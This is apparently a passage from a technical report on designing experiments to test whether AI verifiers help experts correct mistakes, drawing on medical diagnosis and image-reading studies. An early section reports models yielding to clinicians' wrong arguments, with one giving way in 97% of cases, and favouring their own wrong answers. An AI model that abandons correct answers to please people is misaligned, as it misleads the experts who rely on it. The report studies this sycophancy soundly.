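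This suggests that whoever sets the question should name the panel, the group and the time point when the question allows it. Models also need to be asked more than once. When Lu and colleagues changed only the order of the answer options, Qwen3.5-35B changed its answer on a third of the questions, although its accuracy stayed at about 67%. A single verdict from such a model may therefore depend partly on how the question was laid out.

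### How the expert's answer sways the verifier

The hints in *CrossPanel* were correct. An expert's draft also gives the verifier hints about where to look and what to find, but these may be wrong. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such input on written medical cases rather than figures. The study ran each of 21 configurations of eight models 20 times on each of 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In some runs the model received only the case and listed possible diagnoses. In others it also received a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

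When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than without the list. Some of this gain may come from copying the list. For the misleading version, the researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might propose. The models then included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning, but by 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

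A verifier may face stronger pressure than the misleading lists applied, because the lists only left out the right diagnosis, whereas an expert who misreads a figure asserts something false. Lopez and colleagues came closer to that situation in a second experiment, in which a model committed to a diagnosis and a clinician's message then argued for another. When the model had been right and the message argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o gave way in 97.0% of cases and GPT-5 with reasoning in about 6% to 7%. When the model had been wrong and the message argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-4o gave way every time, but GPT-5 with reasoning only about 27% of the time.

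Both tendencies are a problem in a verifier. A model that agrees as readily as GPT-4o would probably endorse most of what an expert wrote, so it would raise few false alarms but also catch few errors. A model as resistant to correction as GPT-5 with reasoning would flag answers that conflict with its own first reading of the figure. That is useful if the reading is right, but if it is wrong, the expert will have trouble getting the model to withdraw a false alarm.

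It isn't clear whether experts should give the verifier their reasons along with their answers. When a clinician asserted a wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct one in 45.7% of cases if the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% if the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often when the clinician gave reasons (42.9%) than when the clinician didn't (73.9%).

Lopez and colleagues tested a simple remedy on three models. They told the model that the clinician was not confident, that the clinician was inexperienced, or both. For GPT-5 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash, each version removed the loss caused by misleading lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recovered its smaller loss. None of the versions reduced the benefit of good lists. A workflow for figure questions could easily attach a similar sentence to every expert's answer, but the effect may not be the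 same when the evidence is an image.

Another remedy is to have the model answer before it sees the expert's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for compliant models but did not test it as a remedy. It may not be enough, because GPT-4o had already chosen a diagnosis when it gave way in their second experiment. Jin and colleagues tested a version on medical images by having models answer the question again with the first answer hidden, then comparing the two answers. Detection rates fell to between 5% and 17%, because the models usually repeated the mistake they were supposed to catch.

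However, the models made those mistakes themselves. There is no particular reason to expect a model that rereads the kidney panel to repeat a biologist's mistake, so having the model answer first could work much better on experts' answers. To keep the model from then changing its answer to match the expert's, a separate session could compare the two answers and flag any disagreement, like the simple verifier described earlier.

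### Who wrote the answers

The tests differ in whose work the models had to judge or take into account.

| Test | Material | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Answers about medical images | The tested models |
| Ansari and colleagues | Claims about scientific figures | Models, which extracted true claims from papers and altered some of them |
| Lu and colleagues | Answers and explanations about scientific figures | The tested models |
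| Lopez and colleagues, main experiment | Diagnoses and next steps for written cases | Researchers, who drew on published discussions by clinicians and edited the misleading versions |
| Lopez and colleagues, additional data | Diagnoses and next steps for six written cases | Clinicians who had worked on the cases |

Only the additional data of Lopez and colleagues contain real mistakes by experts. In 25 of the 92 submissions, the clinician missed the right diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The results resembled those of the main experiment, but only GPT-4o was tested, and the cases had no figures. None of these tests measures how often a verifier catches an expert's real misreading of a scientific figure.

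The detection rate for experts' errors could be higher than the rates above. Jin and colleagues had each of their six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. This effect should not occur when an expert wrote the wrong answer unaided.

Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than artificial ones. An altered claim in M2-Verify can be implausible enough for a model to reject without looking at the figure. The biologist's wrong answer in the invented example is plausible, and its values appear in the figure.

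The false alarm rate of 16% probably understates how often models would flag right answers by someone else, because it comes from models that judged their own answers. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models tested by Jin and colleagues accepted their own right answers 5 to 14 percentage points more often than right answers from other models. False alarms may be even more common with experts' answers if experts write in shorthand or leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

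## Separating the verifier's effect from the expert's own revision

Suppose a group of biologists answers figure questions with 75% accuracy, then revises after seeing a verifier's flags and explanations and reaches 86%. Some of the 11-point gain may come from looking at the figures again rather than from the verifier. Separating the two effects requires comparing this result with the accuracy biologists reach when they recheck their answers without the verifier.

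### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Experts who revise an answer after feedback also get more time to think about it. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes research in which residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed complex cases more accurately after deliberate reflection. According to the review, the improvement may have come from less biased thinking or simply from the extra time.

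An expert's score can also rise by chance. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an unusually low score to be followed by a higher one, because bad luck contributed to the low score. Suppose 100 equally good experts each have a 70% chance of getting any question right. On a test of 20 questions, the ten lowest scorers would average about 51%. On 20 new questions, the same ten would average about 70% without help. If researchers gave a verifier only to experts who had done badly on a first test, they would see a large improvement even if the verifier were useless.

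Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, model an expert who judges the same case twice without remembering the first judgement. If the expert has a probability P of being right each time, the two judgements differ with probability 2P(1 − P). At 80% accuracy on 100 equally hard images, 32 judgements would change, 16 from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, so accuracy would stay at 80%. But a study that followed only the 20 wrong answers would find 16 of them corrected, an apparent correction rate of 80% without any verifier. Experts who remember their first answer change far fewer, so the apparent correction rate is lower in practice, but it has the same cause.

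Regression to the mean can also look like a special benefit for weak experts. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* tested software that helps doctors score brain scans after a stroke. The doctors with the lowest unassisted performance improved most, and the gap between doctors narrowed. A useful verifier would produce this pattern because weak experts have more errors to correct, but a useless one would also produce it if some of the low scorers had been unlucky when working unassisted.

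### What experts achieve by looking again

The largest body of evidence on unaided revision comes from exams. An article from NYU's Stern School of Business describes a review of 33 studies, none of which found that test takers did worse by changing answers. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) reports that most people mistakenly think they should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice test, partly because changing a right answer causes more regret than keeping a wrong one.

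The gains are small, however. In *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, Ouyang, Harik and colleagues examined the responses of 27,830 people taking an American medical licensing exam. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average examinee went back to 16 questions but changed only 1.4 answers. Of these, 0.59 went from wrong to right, 0.40 from right to wrong, and most of the rest from one wrong answer to another. The average score rose by 0.4 percentage points. Stronger examinees made 1.58 corrections for every right answer they changed to a wrong one, compared with 1.28 among those who failed.

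Doctors in training seem to do somewhat better when they revise their own answers to diagnosis questions. *Blink or Think* (Hess, Lipner and colleagues, 2014) found that 500 residents changed 12% of their answers to 80 such questions in a board exam. Changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as the reverse. Those figures imply a gain of at most about four percentage points, and less if some changes were from one wrong answer to another.

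A study of verifiers needs to know how experts revise their answers on a second look without help, and two experiments come closer to measuring this. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues had 47 residents diagnose 16 written cases quickly and then invited them to reconsider every diagnosis. The residents spent an average of 97 seconds on a case the first time and 17 seconds the second. They revised only 60 of 745 diagnoses. If partly correct diagnoses count as wrong, 16 went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The correction rate was therefore 3.7% and the loss rate 1.0%, and accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.2%. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that residents who missed a diagnosis often lacked the knowledge to recognise it on a second look.

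Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, in *Think Twice*, randomly assigned 167 physicians to four ways of reconsidering their diagnoses of eight difficult cases. Physicians who only saw the case again raised their average score from 0.21 to 0.23, where 1 is a perfect score. Those who first had to list findings in favour of their diagnosis went from 0.24 to 0.31, those who listed findings against it from 0.22 to 0.26, and those who did both from 0.19 to 0.25. The gains did not differ significantly between groups, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of a few hundredths for the groups that listed findings. Those groups also spent longer on the second look, 108 to 129 seconds compared with 79, so any advantage could have come from the extra time.

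Reconsidering an answer does not always improve it. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and their changes were as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Reading medical images is closer to answering figure questions, but most studies of it measure how consistent experts are without asking them to revise. Litvinova and colleagues analysed data from 102 radiologists who read the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist gave a different diagnosis the second time for 21% of the images. Among 13 physicians who read 300 images of the lower spine twice, the rate was 13%. Changes were more likely when the expert had been unsure or when experts disagreed about the image. Some of these changes must have been corrections, and a study of a verifier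 could easily attribute such corrections to the verifier.

In *Improving Medical Image Decision Making by Leveraging Metacognitive Processes and Representational Similarity*, Hasan, Trueblood and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy a second reading can add. They had 22 pathologists and laboratory professionals classify 60 difficult images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, and then classify rotated versions of the same images. Average accuracy was 71.6%. Keeping the more confident of an expert's two answers for each image raised it to 73.8%.

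| Study | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Licensing exam, multiple choice | – | – | 0.4 |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Written cases | 41.5% | 43.2% | 1.7 |
| Mamede and colleagues, no guidance | Difficult written cases | 21% | 23% | 2 |
| Hasan and colleagues | Cell images, more confident of two answers | 71.6% | 73.8% | 2.2 |

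A second look cannot fix an error that the expert makes every time. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* includes a small test in which two ophthalmologists looked for a sign of severe eye disease in photographs of premature babies' retinas. One rated 14 of the 18 positive images as healthy and the other rated 17 as healthy, both with high confidence. When they saw ten of the test's images again, both gave the same grades. The correct labels came from full eye examinations, so single photographs may not have contained enough information. A scientific figure without a scale bar poses the same problem.

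When the answer is a number, averaging two guesses can help even if the second is no better than the first. If a biologist reads a bar as 28 and later as 33, and the true value is 30, the average of 30.5 is closer than either reading. Vul and Pashler had people answer eight general knowledge questions twice and found that the average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger when people made the second guess three weeks later, probably because the first guess influenced them less.

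In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) compared ways of getting the second guess by having 101 students estimate the dates of historical events. Some students simply estimated again, and averaging their two estimates improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Others had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and then estimate again. Averaging their two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1 points. Averaging one student's estimate with another student's improved it by 7.1 points.

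The instruction to assume an error is much like an uninformative flag, so a verifier that flagged estimates at random might still help experts who averaged their two readings. However, it is disputed whether the instruction itself helps. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* reanalysed the data with accuracy measures that do not depend on how often people repeat their first answer, and the instruction's advantage disappeared. Herzog and Hertwig maintain that the instruction has a benefit of its own.

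The advantage of asking someone else is less disputed. *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), a summary of research on three large sets of real-world estimates, reports that averaging many guesses by one person is hardly ever better than averaging two people's guesses. A laboratory choosing between a verifier and a colleague as a second reader should therefore test both.

None of these studies measured unaided revision of answers about scientific figures. The gain could be larger for figure questions than for diagnosis, because an expert who looked at the wrong panel already has the knowledge to correct the mistake. It could also be close to zero if experts glance at the same panel again. A study of verifiers therefore has to measure the gain from unaided revision with its own experts and questions.

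### The arms of a clean experiment

All the experts first answer the questions without help, and the researchers record these answers. The next step depends on the *arm*, the group to which the researchers assigned the expert or question. The accuracies below are illustrative.

| Arm | What happens after the first answer | Final accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer kept | Nothing | 75% | – |
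| Unaided second look | The expert sees the figure again and may revise | 78% | +3 |
| Random flags | The same, but with flags on randomly chosen answers | 77% | −1 |
| Real flags | The same, but with the verifier's flags | 84% | +7 |
| Real flags with explanations | The verifier also gives its reasons | 86% | +2 |

The raw gain was 11 points. Looking again added 3 points, being flagged at random subtracted 1, the information in the verifier's flags added 7, and the explanations added 2.

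The unaided second look has to match the real workflow except for the feedback, so the experts need to see the figure again. In *Do you have to re-examine to reconsider your diagnosis?* (Sibbald, de Bruin and Cavalcanti, 2013), residents examined a heart simulator and then received a checklist, which improved their diagnoses only if they could examine the simulator again. The unaided experts should also have as much time as the experts who get feedback.

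Random flags control for the doubt that any flag creates, whether or not there is a reason for it. That doubt could help an expert who is too reluctant to change answers, or lead one to abandon a right answer. To measure this effect, the researchers flag the same share of answers as the verifier does, but choose them at random. The verifier in the earlier worked example flags 70% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. With experts at 75% accuracy, it flags about 29 answers in 100, of which about 18 are wrong. If the researchers choose 29 answers at random, only about seven are wrong. Experts in both arms see the same number of flags, so the seven-point difference between 77% and 84% comes from the verifier's better selection of answers to flag.

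The random flags must look and sound like real ones. If the experts realise the flags are worthless, they will start to ignore them, and the arm will become an unaided second look. Short sessions reduce this risk. The researchers should also tell the experts beforehand that flags can be wrong, and explain the random flags afterwards.

The two-point gain with explanations is harder to interpret, because an explanation such as "the grey bar is at 40 and the blue bar is at 30" contains the answer, and experts may have copied it. A variant of this arm could use explanations that identify the right panel and time point but leave the expert to read the values.

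Which difference matters depends on the question. A laboratory deciding whether to buy the verifier should compare 86% with 78%, a gain of eight points, because it could ask its experts to look twice without buying anything. Researchers who want to know how much the content of the feedback contributes should compare 86% with 77%, a difference of nine points.

### Whether the expert's answer adds anything

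The model-alone arm, in which the model never sees the experts' answers, tests whether including the experts improves the final answers. If the model alone scores 80% in the example, the combination of expert and verifier beats it by six points, so the experts are contributing something. If the model alone scores 90%, it beats the combination by four points, even though the verifier has made the experts more accurate.

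When a model rewrites experts' drafts, it is essential to include an arm in which the model answers alone. Suppose biologists' drafts are 75% accurate and the model's rewrites are 86% accurate. If the model alone also scores 86%, it could have produced equally accurate answers from the figures without the drafts, so the 11-point gain may not come from correcting them. If the model alone scores 82%, the drafts add four points, perhaps because they point to the right panel. If it scores 89%, the drafts lower its accuracy by three points.

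For a fair comparison, the model working alone should have the same figures, instructions and number of attempts as the model in the rewriting workflow. If the rewriting workflow lets the model check its work three times, the model-alone arm should too. Otherwise, extra computation may explain gains that seem to come from the drafts.

The experts' drafts can contribute even when the model alone and the workflow have equal average scores, and comparing their answers question by question reveals this. Both might get 86 of 100 right but differ on 20 questions, with the drafts helping on ten and hurting on the other ten. In that case, the drafts contain useful information that the workflow does not use well.

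### Assigning, scoring and counting answers

Researchers can randomise by question, so that each expert answers some questions in every arm, or by expert, so that each expert stays in one arm. Randomising by question compares experts with themselves, so differences in ability cancel out. But what happens on one question can affect how the expert answers later ones. A biologist who learns from a flag to check panel titles will also check them on questions in the unaided arm, which makes the verifier look less useful. Random flags cause a worse problem, because an expert who has seen several bad flags will trust the verifier's real flags less.

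Randomising by expert avoids such spillover but requires more people, since the arms may start with experts of different ability. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, the four groups' first scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.24. The analysis can use the first answers to adjust for these differences. An experiment with random flags should probably keep each expert in one arm and use every question in every arm, so that no arm gets easier figures.

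The experts should not know which arm they are in when they give their first answers. Someone who expects a verifier to catch mistakes may take less care, which lowers the starting accuracy and inflates the gain. Instructions can have the same effect. Monteiro and colleagues and Mamede and colleagues both encouraged participants to work quickly the first time, which may have left them more mistakes to correct on the second look than if they had worked carefully.

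Graders should not know which arm an answer comes from, or whether it is a first or a final answer. Mamede and colleagues had two specialists score every diagnosis without knowing how the physician had reconsidered it, and a third settled disagreements. The style of a prose answer about a figure may reveal its arm, for instance if the expert has pasted in the verifier's wording. Graders should also score an unchanged answer only once, so that inconsistent scoring is not counted as a correction or a loss.

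The test for a change in an arm's accuracy should be paired. *McNemar's test* ignores answers that stayed right or stayed wrong and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Monteiro and colleagues' data contain 16 corrections and three losses. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because the test treats each diagnosis as independent, although each resident gave several.

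A paired test needs far fewer answers than a comparison of two separate groups. Suppose a second look changes 5% of all answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 75% to 78%. With the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false positive), a paired test needs about 600 answers. Comparing two separate groups at 75% and 78% would take about 3,100 answers in each.

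Differences between arms usually require separate groups. If the two arms have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Comparison in the example | Difference in points | Answers needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided second look and real flags with explanations | 8 | 360 |
| Random flags and real flags | 7 | 500 |
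| Real flags with and without explanations | 2 | 5,000 |
| Unaided second look and random flags | 1 | 27,000 |

A small experiment could therefore measure the verifier's overall benefit but not the effect of explanations. Almost no experiment could detect the one-point harm from random flags. If resources are limited, testing the unaided second look should take priority over testing random flags.

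These numbers assume that all answers are independent, but answers by the same expert tend to resemble each other. If each expert answers m questions and the correlation between an expert's answers is r, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 questions per expert and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 975 answers instead of 500, which requires 49 experts.

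The study should use as many different figures as it can. If 49 experts all answer the same 20 questions, they provide 980 answers, but the result may depend on which 20 figures the researchers happened to choose. The analysis should allow for differences between questions as well as between experts, as Litvinova and colleagues did in their reanalysis of medical images.

### A real case: diagnosing with search or with a model

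McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, ran an experiment with several of these features. They tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model that Google had trained for medical reasoning, on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty internal medicine physicians took part in ten pairs matched by experience, and both members of a pair worked on the same cases. Each physician first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help, then made a new list. For the new list, one member of the pair could use internet search and other references, and the other could use these and AMIE. The researchers randomly chose who got AMIE for each case.

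Specialists who knew the final diagnosis rated the lists without knowing where they came from. The main measure was *top-10 accuracy*, the share of cases where the list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one. It was 33.6% before assistance, 44.4% after search and 51.7% after AMIE.

McDuff and colleagues also report how many lists gained or lost the right diagnosis, so we can calculate each arm's starting accuracy, correction rate and loss rate.

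| | Search | AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the first list | 109 (36.1%) | 94 (31.1%) |
| Gained the right diagnosis | 37 | 73 |
| Lost the right diagnosis | 12 | 11 |
| Right diagnosis on the final list | 134 (44.4%) | 156 (51.7%) |
| Correction rate | 19.2% | 35.1% |
| Loss rate | 11.0% | 11.7% |

In a before-and-after comparison, physicians using AMIE gained 20.5 points. But physicians who had only search gained 8.3 points, so about two-fifths of the apparent benefit could have come from looking again with ordinary tools. Both groups lost correct answers at almost the same rate, so AMIE's advantage came from additional corrections. Extra time does not explain this advantage, because physicians in both groups spent just over seven minutes on the new list.

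The size of AMIE's advantage over search is less clear, because the AMIE arm happened to start five points lower. The difference in final accuracy is 7.3 points, but this doesn't account for the lower start. The difference in gains is about 12 points, but this probably overstates AMIE's advantage, since an arm that starts low by chance has more errors to correct and tends to improve even without help. If both arms had started at 33.6% and kept their correction and loss rates, the difference would have been about ten points.

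McDuff and colleagues compared final accuracy using McNemar's test, pairing the two physicians who had worked on each case, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The test statistic implies that only the physician with AMIE listed the right diagnosis in about 62 cases, and only the one with search did in about 40. So even with 302 cases, the study was only just large enough to detect a difference of seven points.

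Top-10 accuracy also favours longer lists. The average list had 6.4 diagnoses before assistance, 6.9 after search and 7.6 after AMIE, so AMIE may have helped partly by leading physicians to list more diagnoses. Figure questions usually have one answer, so a closer parallel is how often the right diagnosis came first, which was 24.3% after search and 25.2% after AMIE. The AMIE arm started with lower accuracy, which may hide some benefit here too, but the main result probably overstates how much a similar tool would help with single-answer questions.

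The experiment also tested AMIE alone, and it did better than the physicians who used it. Its lists included the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 51.7% for those physicians, and put it first in 29.2%, compared with 25.2%. The specialists also rated AMIE's own lists as more appropriate. AMIE had only the text of each case, while the physicians also saw images and tables. McDuff and colleagues suggest that physicians held on to their initial diagnoses, and that writing them down first may have strengthened this tendency. If so, recording a first answer, which any study of correction has to do, may make experts less willing to accept a right correction.

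The study had no arm in which physicians looked again without any tools, so it cannot separate the effect of a second look from that of search. The physicians asked AMIE for possible diagnoses, typically with two questions per case, but it did not automatically check their lists and so was not acting as a verifier. The experiment shows that a model's suggestions can add to what experts achieve by revising with ordinary tools, but it does not measure the value of a verifier's flag.

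## Experiments in which experts revise after seeing AI output

The physicians in the AMIE experiment asked a model questions while they revised their lists of diagnoses. Several other medical experiments come closer to expert revision. In these, the model usually gives its own answer instead of judging the expert's, but an answer that contradicts the expert's works much like marking it as wrong and suggesting a correction.

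### Specialists who reconsidered their diagnoses

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE, a language model they trained on medical material and connected to a search engine for medical papers. PULSE lists possible diagnoses in eight separate rounds, merges the lists into ten candidates, looks up papers on each candidate, and uses a summary of the papers to choose its final answer. The test used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE and physicians each gave a first choice and three alternatives, which GPT-5.1 compared with the reference diagnosis.

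| Working alone | First choice right | Right diagnosis among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| PULSE | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Junior specialists | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents | 23.4% | 30.7% |

Five junior specialists then read PULSE's output and diagnosed the cases again. All five improved, and their final first-choice accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 56.1%. They corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong first choices, including those where PULSE was wrong too. None of the five reached PULSE's 57.3%, so using PULSE's first choices directly would have been more accurate on these cases.

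Huang and colleagues plot the loss rates, the share of right first choices that specialists changed to wrong ones, without printing the values, but their other numbers imply lower limits. One specialist started with 29 right and 53 wrong first choices and corrected 25 of the wrong ones. Those corrections alone would have raised the total to 54 right, but no specialist finished with more than 46. This specialist must therefore have changed at least eight of the 29 right answers to wrong ones, a loss rate of at least 28%. By the same reasoning, the specialist with the best unaided score lost at least eight of 38 right answers (21%), and the one with the lowest correction rate lost at least five of 34 (15%). These limits are hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' statement that physicians rarely gave up a right diagnosis when PULSE was wrong.

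The specialists still became more accurate because their initial accuracy was so low. With a correction rate of 47% and a loss rate of at least 28%, the break-even starting accuracy is at most 63%. The senior specialist, who did not take part in this experiment, started at 65.9% and would have become less accurate at those rates. A senior physician might well have rejected more of the bad advice, but the experiment did not test that.

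PULSE's first choice was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases. After reading its output, each specialist was also wrong in 32 to 35 of those cases. Each also gave a wrong first choice in four to ten of the 47 cases that PULSE got right. Their final answers were therefore close to PULSE's, except that they rejected a few of its correct suggestions.

The specialist with the lowest unaided score ranked the right diagnosis first in only 14.6% of cases, but included it among the four listed in 63.4%. After reading PULSE's output, the same specialist ranked it first in at least 47.6%. Many of these corrections may have moved a diagnosis from lower on the list to the top. Advice might similarly help someone who had considered both readings of a figure and picked the wrong one.

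The experiment did not test how much the specialists would improve by rereading the cases without AI output. Their average gain after seeing it was between 15 and 20 percentage points. In studies by Monteiro, Mamede and their colleagues, physicians asked to reconsider without guidance gained about two points. Rereading probably explains only a small part of the improvement, though these specialists might have gained more from it than those physicians did.

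### Seeing the AI's answer from the start

Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output together with the case. The specialists' first choices were right in 45.1% to 59.8% of cases. The residents' were right in 48.8% to 62.2%, compared with an average of 23.4% for the residents who had worked alone. At least one resident who saw the output did better than PULSE.

These six physicians agreed with PULSE less than the five who had answered first. They were right in three to 14 of the cases that PULSE got wrong, but wrong in six to 20 of the cases that it got right. Their lower agreement is surprising because committing to an answer first might be expected to make people more independent. McDuff and colleagues suspected that it made their physicians cling to their first diagnoses. Huang and colleagues' interpretation is roughly that physicians who have already worked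 through a case may treat the AI's output as the correct answer, while those who get the case and the output together may treat the output as one more piece of information. But only 11 people took part, and each worked in only one of the two ways, so the difference may come from the individuals and not from the order.

A 2026 randomised trial by Selin Everett and colleagues compared the two orders more directly. Physicians diagnosed cases with AI as a first opinion, with AI as a second opinion, or with conventional resources. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, both AI workflows led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but the trial did not show that physicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone. The second-opinion workflow more closely matches expert revision. Its result is better evidence of an AI effect than the before-and-after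 gain with PULSE, because the comparison group also had resources to consult.

Two earlier trials gave physicians access to GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that in the first, from 2024, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 with GPT-4 and 74 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the second, on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Bokov and colleagues note that these physicians did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. The better results of 2026 could reflect stronger models, a workflow that shows every physician the AI's opinion, or both.

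Studies sometimes report how often experts revise their answers, but the revision rate is a poor measure of accuracy. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye specialists revised 32.3% of their lists of diagnoses and 38.2% of their management plans after reading AMIE's answers. Many of the changes to the plans were additions, such as another scan, a referral or advice to stop smoking. These additions may be useful, but they do not show that the original plan was wrong. The same problem would arise with prose answers about figures, because an expert might add true remarks after seeing the model's output but leave a misreading uncorrected.

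### Experts who revise their readings of images

Examining tissue slides under a microscope, as pathologists do, is closer to answering figure questions than diagnosing written cases is. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover experiment in which the same pathologists read slides with and without AI. Its counts can be rearranged into the four outcomes of a verify-and-correct workflow.

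| Without AI | With AI | Diagnoses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 4,349 | 82.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 0.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 477 | 9.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 406 | 7.7% |

Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The correction rate was 54.0% and the loss rate only 0.7%, so the break-even accuracy is almost 99%. Because a crossover compares separate readings, some of the changes may come from the pathologists' own inconsistency. But inconsistency alone should spoil about as many diagnoses as it corrects, and here there were 15 corrections for every loss.

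The pathologists lost few right answers mainly because the model rarely contradicted one, so the low loss rate does not mean that they were good at spotting its mistakes. Of the 4,381 diagnoses they got right without AI, the model was wrong on at most 54. They stayed right in 22 of those cases and did not in up to 32. A model built for lung slides can keep such contradictions rare on a well-defined set of diagnoses. A general model that reads unfamiliar multi-panel figures would probably contradict right answers more often, and the experts' ability to reject bad advice would then matter much more.

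### Why people turn down good advice

In the results quoted earlier from Berger and colleagues, people accepted 34% of right advice that contradicted them and 20% of wrong advice. These rates come from 41,809 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people. In four of the ten datasets, doctors judged images of skin lesions or videos of growths in the colon. In the other six, mostly lay people judged reviews, news headlines, possibly faked videos and the risk that an offender would be rearrested.

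These averages combine six datasets in which the same people judged the same cases with and without advice, and four in which different people worked with and without it. For those four, Berger and colleagues inferred the acceptance rates from the difference between the groups. The colonoscopy doctors saw each video again at least two weeks later, so some of the changes attributed to advice might have happened anyway.

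To explain the two rates, Berger and colleagues use *signal detection theory*, a method for studying how people pick out real signals from noise. Right advice is the signal, wrong advice is the noise, and accepting the advice amounts to reporting a signal. The theory separates two quantities:

discrimination = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

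The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a discrimination of zero. Bias is positive for people who are generally reluctant to take advice and negative for those who are generally ready to take it.

People accepted 34% of the AI's correct advice and 20% of its wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of 0.43 and a bias of 0.63. They were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they were reluctant to take either. Across the datasets, the AI rightly contradicted people in 21% of cases and wrongly contradicted them in 13%. At these contradiction and acceptance rates, people would correct about seven wrong answers and abandon about three right ones in every 100 decisions, a net gain of about 4.5 right answers before rounding.

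If people were no better at telling right advice from wrong but had no bias against accepting it, they would accept 58.5% of right advice and 41.5% of wrong advice, and the net gain would rise to 6.9. If they stayed as reluctant as before but their discrimination rose to 1, they would accept 45% of right advice and 13% of wrong advice, and the net gain would rise to 7.7. The first change is probably easier, since people would only have to trust the AI more.

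Trusting the AI more improves accuracy only when the AI is right more often than the people who use it. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have improved a lot by taking more of its advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People there had little bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, and further improvement depended on better distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. Berger and colleagues also found no sign that weaker performers took more advice than stronger ones, although the weaker performers had more to gain from it.

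Explanations did not reliably improve discrimination either. In one of the skin-cancer datasets, clinicians diagnosed the same lesions first alone, then with the AI's verdict, and then with the verdict and an explanation that marked the relevant features on the image. They did no better with the explanation than with the verdict alone.

### Letting a second expert break ties

Berger and colleagues propose a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a workflow in which nobody has to judge advice. One person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

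The study used answers that people had already given without AI to work out what each possible pair would have produced, and did not run the workflow with live participants. The tie-breaking method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall.

When the AI correctly contradicted the first person, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time, twice the rate at which people accepted such advice. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received them as advice. Cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so a fresh reader often makes the same mistake. The table below applies these average rates to 100 decisions.

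| Who decides when the person and the AI disagree | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
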